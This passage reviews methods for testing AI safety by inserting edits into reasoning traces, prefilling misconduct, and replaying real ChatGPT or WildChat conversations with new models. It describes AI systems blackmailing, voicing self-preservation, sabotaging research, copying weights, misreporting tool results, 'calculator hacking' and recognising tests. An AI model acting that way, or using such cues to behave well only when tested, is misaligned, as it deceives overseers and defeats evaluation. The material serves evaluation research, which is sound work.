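### Inserted errors in 2026 tests of reasoning models

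von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, made seven kinds of edit to the traces of nine open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. The edits included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models nearly always recovered, though less well after early edits, and irrelevant or misleading text could make the traces more than 200% longer.

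One apparently harmless edit, having another model paraphrase the trace up to the cut, lowered the tested models' accuracy and led them to write fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait". The paraphrase changed the whole preceding trace, while the other edits each changed a single step, so their effects aren't directly comparable. Still, the result shows that replacing a model's own wording with another model's can affect its performance even when the reasoning is correct. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026) nevertheless found that models detected edits to other models' traces about as well as edits to their own.

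Recovery also depends on the task. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted errors into traces by Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary chat model. The final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases in school mathematics, 22.3% in general knowledge and 40.9% in a set of harder reasoning tasks. A model trained for reasoning carried fewer errors through to its answer. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all the variation to difficulty and less than 1% to the kind of edit, but their detailed figures suggest that the kind of edit matters more on at least one task. On the calculation tasks in the hardest set, verbal edits led to a wrong answer in 19% to 24% of cases, while in multistep arithmetic, one of these tasks, changed numbers did so in 64.5%. Some wrong answers may also be unrelated to the edit, because the model is unreliable on the hardest tasks anyway.

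Neither study compares its edits with resampled ones. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four small open models failed to correct their errors mainly because they didn't detect them while writing. But detection wasn't the only difficulty, since the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the error's location was known.

### What resampling costs

The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. With 100 continuations for each sentence, one trace needs about 14,400 continuations. If each is as long as the rest of the original trace, about 2,100 tokens on average, the total is about 30 million tokens. The researchers reduced this total by stopping once the model had settled on an answer. Macar and colleagues call the amount of computation required the method's main limitation and consider the method better suited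 to later analysis than to live monitoring.

A tester who needs only the average effect over many traces can use fewer continuations per trace. Von Recum and colleagues used eight per edit, which gives a margin of error of up to 35 percentage points for a single trace, but they averaged over hundreds of problems.

Rare sentences require even more compute. If the model writes the wanted kind of sentence with probability *q*, getting 100 of them takes about 100/*q* draws. At 8%, the draws take little compute compared with the continuations that follow. At 0.1%, the tester needs about 100,000 draws, or about 3 million tokens at the average sentence length above, for one point in one trace. Loosening the definition of the wanted sentence reduces the number of draws but changes what the test measures.

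Another option is to change the prompt until the model writes the wanted reasoning, and then move that reasoning to the original prompt. Macar and colleagues did this by adding hints at wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They took reasoning that never mentioned the hint, removed the hint from the prompt, and let the model continue from that reasoning. The more of it they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The moved text is off-policy under the original prompt, but it comes from the same model and concerns the same question.

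Sentences that a model almost never writes can still matter when its reasoning trace includes text from elsewhere. Jia and Mu mention tool outputs, retrieved documents and the work of other agents, and inserting an error is the realistic test for these cases.

The choice of traces also limits the conclusions. Bogdan and colleagues used ten problems that their model solved 25% to 75% of the time, since a sentence can't raise the success rate on a problem the model always solves. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that all their models had solved, which makes recovery more likely. The blackmail traces were chosen for their ending, and some continuations would end differently even without an edit. Continuations of the edited trace should therefore be compared with fresh continuations of the unedited trace, not with its original ending.

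Selecting continuations after they are generated can also distort the result. A model may restore a deleted idea a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues also resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer reappeared. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them barely changed the outcome. Removing plans had a larger effect, but part of it comes from how the researchers selected the traces, since a trace in which no plan for blackmail ever appears is unlikely to end in blackmail.

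## Safety tests that use inserted or replayed text

The blackmail scenario in the previous section was easy to study because the models often resorted to blackmail without any inserted text. Most serious misconduct is much rarer. If a model starts to sabotage a user's work once in 100,000 conversations, a tester needs about 10 million conversations to collect 100 cases without prefilled text. Safety testers therefore often prefill the start of the misconduct and see what the model does next. Developers report these results alongside other safety measures. For example, Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 slightly more susceptible to prefilled text than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

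In a different approach, OpenAI has replayed the start of real conversations and had a new model write the next reply. In both kinds of test, the model reads text that is attributed to it but that it didn't write.

### Continuing someone else's misconduct

Wang and colleagues describe a test with 500 artificial transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying a model's weights to an unauthorised place. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts and revised them until Claude Sonnet 4 judged them realistic. The tester cuts each transcript just before one of its later harmful steps and lets the tested model write the next step. A grader records whether the model continues the misconduct in that step and whether it admits that the earlier steps were wrong.

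GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. The models admitted the misconduct less often. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in about 48% of cases, and most models did so in fewer than 10%.

A tester who uses this test to learn what a model would do after starting the misconduct itself has to assume that the model treats the inserted steps as its own. Wang and colleagues checked this assumption by asking each model, after it had written its continuation, whether it had generated the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" in 88% of cases.

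That figure has no control. Measuring how well a model recognises its own text requires both its own transcripts and other people's, which can be combined in a balanced accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[P(\text{"me"}\mid\text{own text})+P(\text{"not me"}\mid\text{inserted text})\Big]$$

A model that always answered "not me" would have a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing, because it would be right about every inserted transcript and wrong about every one of its own. The 88% is only the accuracy on inserted transcripts. Calculating balanced accuracy would also require transcripts of serious misconduct that Opus 4.5 had written itself. Testers insert the misconduct because such transcripts are hard to obtain.

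Other results from the same study suggest that the 88% overstates how well Opus 4.5 recognises its own text. For harmless versions of the same tasks, the researchers could show it both its own transcripts and other models', and its balanced accuracy on a similarly worded question was 50%. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to almost all transcripts of coding tasks, including most of its own successful ones. A "not me" answer may therefore reflect the harmful content or a general habit of answering that way.

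### Detecting an insertion and resisting it

Wang and colleagues ran a properly controlled test using harmless preferences, because a model might reject harmful text simply for being harmful, wherever it came from. GPT-5 wrote thousands of everyday questions, such as whether the tested model prefers tea or coffee, and 1,527 remained after duplicates were removed. The researchers asked each question in seven wordings and kept it only if the model chose the same option every time, which left 652 questions for Opus 4.5.

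The researchers then inserted text that argued for one of the two options. In the main test, the tested model had written this text when told to argue for that option. The text was still off-policy, because the model wouldn't normally have given that answer to the question.

They measured two things. A model *detects* an insertion if it answers "not me" when asked afterwards whether someone inserted any of its text. It *resists* if its final answer departs from the position in the inserted text. The table shows the results for Opus 4.5 when the text argued against its usual preference:

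| Place of the inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| First words of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never reported an insertion in its own unaltered text, so detection rates of 9% to 35% correspond to a balanced accuracy of 55% to 68%. Across all eight models in the study, detection and resistance were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08). In one case, the inserted opening praised a weekend in the city. Opus 4.5 completed the sentence, added more praise, then wrote that it would rather go to the countryside. It didn't report an insertion when asked afterwards.

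The detection rates depend heavily on how the question is asked. When Opus 4.5 could reason before answering, it detected about 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. It detected fewer when the question didn't mention that text might have been inserted. The 9% to 35% range is therefore closer to a lower limit than a fixed property of the model. Four of the eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, almost never detected an ordinary insertion.

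Resistance depended mainly on what the inserted text argued for. All eight models resisted far more often when it contradicted their usual preference, which is unsurprising because resisting text that supports their usual choice means abandoning that choice. The researchers also tried 331 questions about ethics and attitudes such as seeking power. On these questions, Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy in detecting insertions fell from 67% to 53%. When it objected, it criticised the question or described the inserted text as its own mistake, which shows that a model can reject objectionable text without recognising that someone else wrote it.

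### Style, success and hidden tags

Models that detect insertions may be reacting to flaws in the test. Wang and colleagues had other models reword the inserted text without changing its position. This multiplied the odds of detection by almost 5 for Opus 4.5 and by about 23 for Haiku 4.5, but made no difference for Gemini 3 Flash. The rewording had little consistent effect on resistance. When the model writing the insertions was first given five of the tested model's normal answers, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0%.

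Format can also reveal an insertion. Testers couldn't write into the hidden reasoning of the closed models, so they put a visible marker for reasoning at the start of the answer. When Opus 4.5 explained why it thought such a passage was not its own, it mentioned an odd structure in 97% of cases, usually meaning the marker, which it rarely writes in reply to casual questions. Detection in this part of the test may therefore reflect the imitation of hidden reasoning as much as the model's ability to recognise its own words.

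In longer transcripts, some models were more likely to claim work as their own when it had succeeded. After reading a record in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had repaired a program and passed the tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro said that it had done the work itself and remembered the whole thinking process. A tester who compares a model's own successes with another model's failures could mistake this bias for self-recognition.

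Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, caused a further problem. It stored an identifier with each message from GPT-5.2, and when the researchers reloaded the transcripts for another model, it added these identifiers to the text as tags. The tested model could see the tags, but people reading the transcripts in Inspect's viewer couldn't. Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages. Across about 100 chat transcripts, it attributed the text to someone else 34% of the time with the tags and 10% of the time without them.

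Performance also varied with the kind of transcript. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding tasks and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% on coding tasks and 74% on chats. Researchers therefore can't use a detection rate from one kind of test to correct the results of another.

### Models rarely mention insertions unprompted

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from public collections and replaced one of the assistant's turns in each with text from another source. All 14 tested models read the same conversations. When asked how suspicious a turn looked, Claude Opus 4.6 rated a replaced turn higher than an original one about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

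When the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of cases. In one conversation, a user was upset about a Holocaust denier, and the researchers replaced an assistant turn with a passage about LangChain, a software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the chance of tampering at 100% when they asked about that turn, but when they asked it to continue, it offered the user support and didn't mention the passage.

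The tested models didn't write the original turns in this experiment either, so it measures whether a model notices that one turn doesn't match the rest. But the models rarely remarked on the insertions, so a tester can't conclude from a few transcripts without complaints that the insertions had no effect. Opus 4.5 often returned to its usual preference without saying that anything was wrong, and G. and Lindsey found in their entropy experiments that a model's predictions change on text it didn't write.

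### How a good score can be misread

A model that declines to continue misconduct may be correcting what it takes to be its own behaviour, which is what the tester wants to measure. But it may also be ignoring text it recognises as someone else's, or behaving well because it recognises a test. Wang and colleagues add that newer models may be better at noticing actions the user never authorised.

Suppose a model treats a share *d* of the transcripts as someone else's and declines to continue in a share *a* of those. It declines in a share *b* of the transcripts that it treats as its own. The overall score is then

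$$R = d\,a + (1-d)\,b$$

The tester wants to know *b* but observes only *R*. If *R* is 93% and *d* is 88%, *b* could be as low as 42%, because the model might decline every transcript that it attributes to someone else. If *d* is only 35%, *b* must be at least 89%. The same good score therefore supports very different conclusions, depending on how often the model recognises the insertion. (These figures are invented, and *d* is hard to measure because the answer to a direct question may not match how the model treated the text while continuing it.)

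A high score can still be genuine. On the questions about ethics and power, Opus 4.5 rejected most of the inserted reasoning and showed almost no sign of detecting the insertion. But those questions were short and had only two options, so the result may not hold for long agent transcripts.

The test measures what a model does after misconduct has begun, so a bad score doesn't show how often the model would begin it. The transcript may put the model in a situation it would never reach by itself. A model with a 40% chance of continuing doesn't necessarily commit misconduct in 40% of its tasks, and may not commit it in any.

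### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's method, called deployment simulation, estimates how often misconduct will occur in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies users.
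2. Cut each conversation after one of the user's messages.
3. Let the new model write the next reply.
4. Have a grading model look for known kinds of misconduct in that reply, and search the replies for new kinds.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. The forecasts cover 20 kinds of behaviour, from hateful content to false claims about finished work. For the earlier releases, the researchers made the forecasts in retrospect.

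Williams and colleagues registered predictions for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, which the main results use. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. After seeing those rates, the team corrected two errors, and both corrections made their method look worse.

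The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, as cases per 100,000 replies. The error is the larger of the predicted and real rates divided by the smaller, so an error of 1 means the two rates match. The last column gives the error of a forecast that assumes no change from GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 | Error | Error if no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
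| Presenting facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for calculator hacking was the worst of the 20. Across the three forecast releases, forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75.

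Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are real prompts that earlier models handled badly. Among the 13 cases where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, the simulation estimated the rates more accurately than the challenging prompts on 6 of 9 kinds of content.

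The forecast of no change was harder to beat. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but it was no better on average by the statistical score the researchers had chosen in advance. Among the 11 behaviours whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate for 8. That comparison somewhat favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in all 11 cases, and nobody knows in advance which rates will change that much.

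### The earlier replies still come from another model

Each replayed conversation contains real requests from a user, but the earlier replies come from the old model. When GPT-5.4 continues a conversation that GPT-5.2 began, the context is off-policy for GPT-5.4, even though nobody wrote it for a test. The user's later messages also react to the old model's replies. Only a conversation cut after the user's first message avoids both problems, because it contains no earlier replies.

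Williams and colleagues estimated how much the old context matters. Let *r*(A→B) be the rate at which model A misbehaves when it continues conversations that model B began, and *r*(A) its real rate in use. Then the ratio of the forecast to the real rate splits into two parts:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

Using conversations from the old model's time can introduce errors into the forecast, and so can differences between the simulation and the real product. If the old conversations doubled a rate and the simulation halved it, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would look perfect.

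For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Replacing the earlier replies therefore seems to have added fairly little error here. However, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related models, and the method covers only one new reply, so the new model cannot build on its own mistakes. In early trials, the researchers found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those trials used ordinary ChatGPT conversations. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, models became less accurate over many turns as errors built up in their history.

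Replayed conversations also look much less like tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether complete conversations came from a test or from real use:

| Source | Judged to be a test |
|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% |
| Conventional tests | 98.9–100% |

GPT-5.2 also reasoned openly about being in a safety test in 0.007% of simulated conversations and 0.018% of real ones, compared with 26.8% in a set of tests for scheming. This result suggests that the requests and the setting were realistic. It can't show whether a new model notices that an older one wrote the earlier replies, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had begun itself. The researchers also didn't ask the models who had written the earlier replies, whereas Wang and colleagues did.

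### Simulating tools

A conversation is harder to replay realistically when the model uses tools. A coding agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network, and the results depend on things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, but recreating the exact state of those systems is often impractical.

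Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model had access to the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only versions of network services. A second model then saw the real continuation and the simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

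A realistic continuation can still contain a false result. In Pakhomov and colleagues' experiments, agents did worse when their record disagreed with the state of a database, and a simulated tool can create the same kind of disagreement. The copy of the code reduces this risk for commands that need only the code, because the simulator can run them. For other tools, the original record becomes less useful the further the new model departs from it.

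*Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer service agents, describes the same limit. Its simulation ran 100 conversations in under ten minutes and caught failed tool calls before customers encountered them. But tools that change anything returned invented responses in the right format, so the simulation did not test lasting changes or side effects.

### Public conversations as a substitute

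Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead tested WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misconduct in the replies with those in real use.

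The forecasts were off by a factor of roughly three on average, but individual forecasts could be much further off, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11. Williams and colleagues, who used three of the five models, report an average error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

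The substitute was much weaker for the six kinds of misconduct most closely tied to tool use and long tasks, such as false claims about background work. Errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. Most of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and few resemble the work people now give agents. Outside testers also lack access to the models' private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6 to 4.0 for misconduct other than forbidden content. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled.

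Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies. Their ranking agreed almost perfectly with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, for the 11 models that appeared in both tests. They suggest that both methods may mainly reflect common failures, such as poor judgement about when to refuse, rather than rare, serious misconduct. The ranking barely changed when a second model did the grading, but both graders were OpenAI models and could share a preference for the company's own models.

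### Choosing between insertion and replay

The two approaches measure different parts of the same risk. Let *s* be a rare situation, such as an agent having already begun to sabotage its task, and *m* further misconduct in that situation. The rate of such misconduct in use is

$$P(s)\,P(m\mid s)$$

Tests with inserted text estimate only *P*(*m* | *s*), and the estimate is good only if the inserted situation resembles one the model would create itself. Replay can estimate the whole product, but it needs a sample with enough cases.

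If an event occurs at rate *p*, a sample of about 3/*p* conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case. With 100,000 conversations, a tester can expect to see events that occur at rates of about 0.003% or higher. For an event that occurs once in 10 million conversations, the tester would need about 30 million conversations, and a sample of one million would contain a case only about 10% of the time. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations likely to cause trouble and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This method still fails if the new model can do things that users never asked of the old one.

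Finding a new kind of misconduct takes more than one case. In their audit of GPT-5.4, the researchers assumed they would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and they found no new kinds. Their only evidence that the search works is that it retrospectively found calculator hacking in simulated replies from GPT-5.1.

| | Inserted misconduct | Replay of private conversations | Replay of WildChat |
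|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier replies | Written for the test | From a recent model in real use | From GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in real use |
| Realism | Often low, and depends on style and format | High for chats, lower with tools | Real but dated requests, few long tasks |
| Rare events | The tester can create as many cases as needed | Needs very large samples | Needs very large samples |
| Rate in use | Not measured | Average error of 1.75 | Average error of about 2.4 to 3 |
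| Outside access | Only where the model accepts the insertion | Developer only | Open to anyone who can query the model |

OpenAI's safety tests use both difficult and representative prompts. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that error rates on the difficult prompts do not represent average use.

Williams and colleagues' set of private conversations also leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data, so their rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

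Wang and colleagues tested insertion on 75 combinations of model and provider, and only 23 reliably continued a sentence that the tester had begun. Outside testers can replay WildChat conversations with many more models because those conversations end with a user's message. However, the testers still need the developer's private data to check whether the resulting rates match real use.
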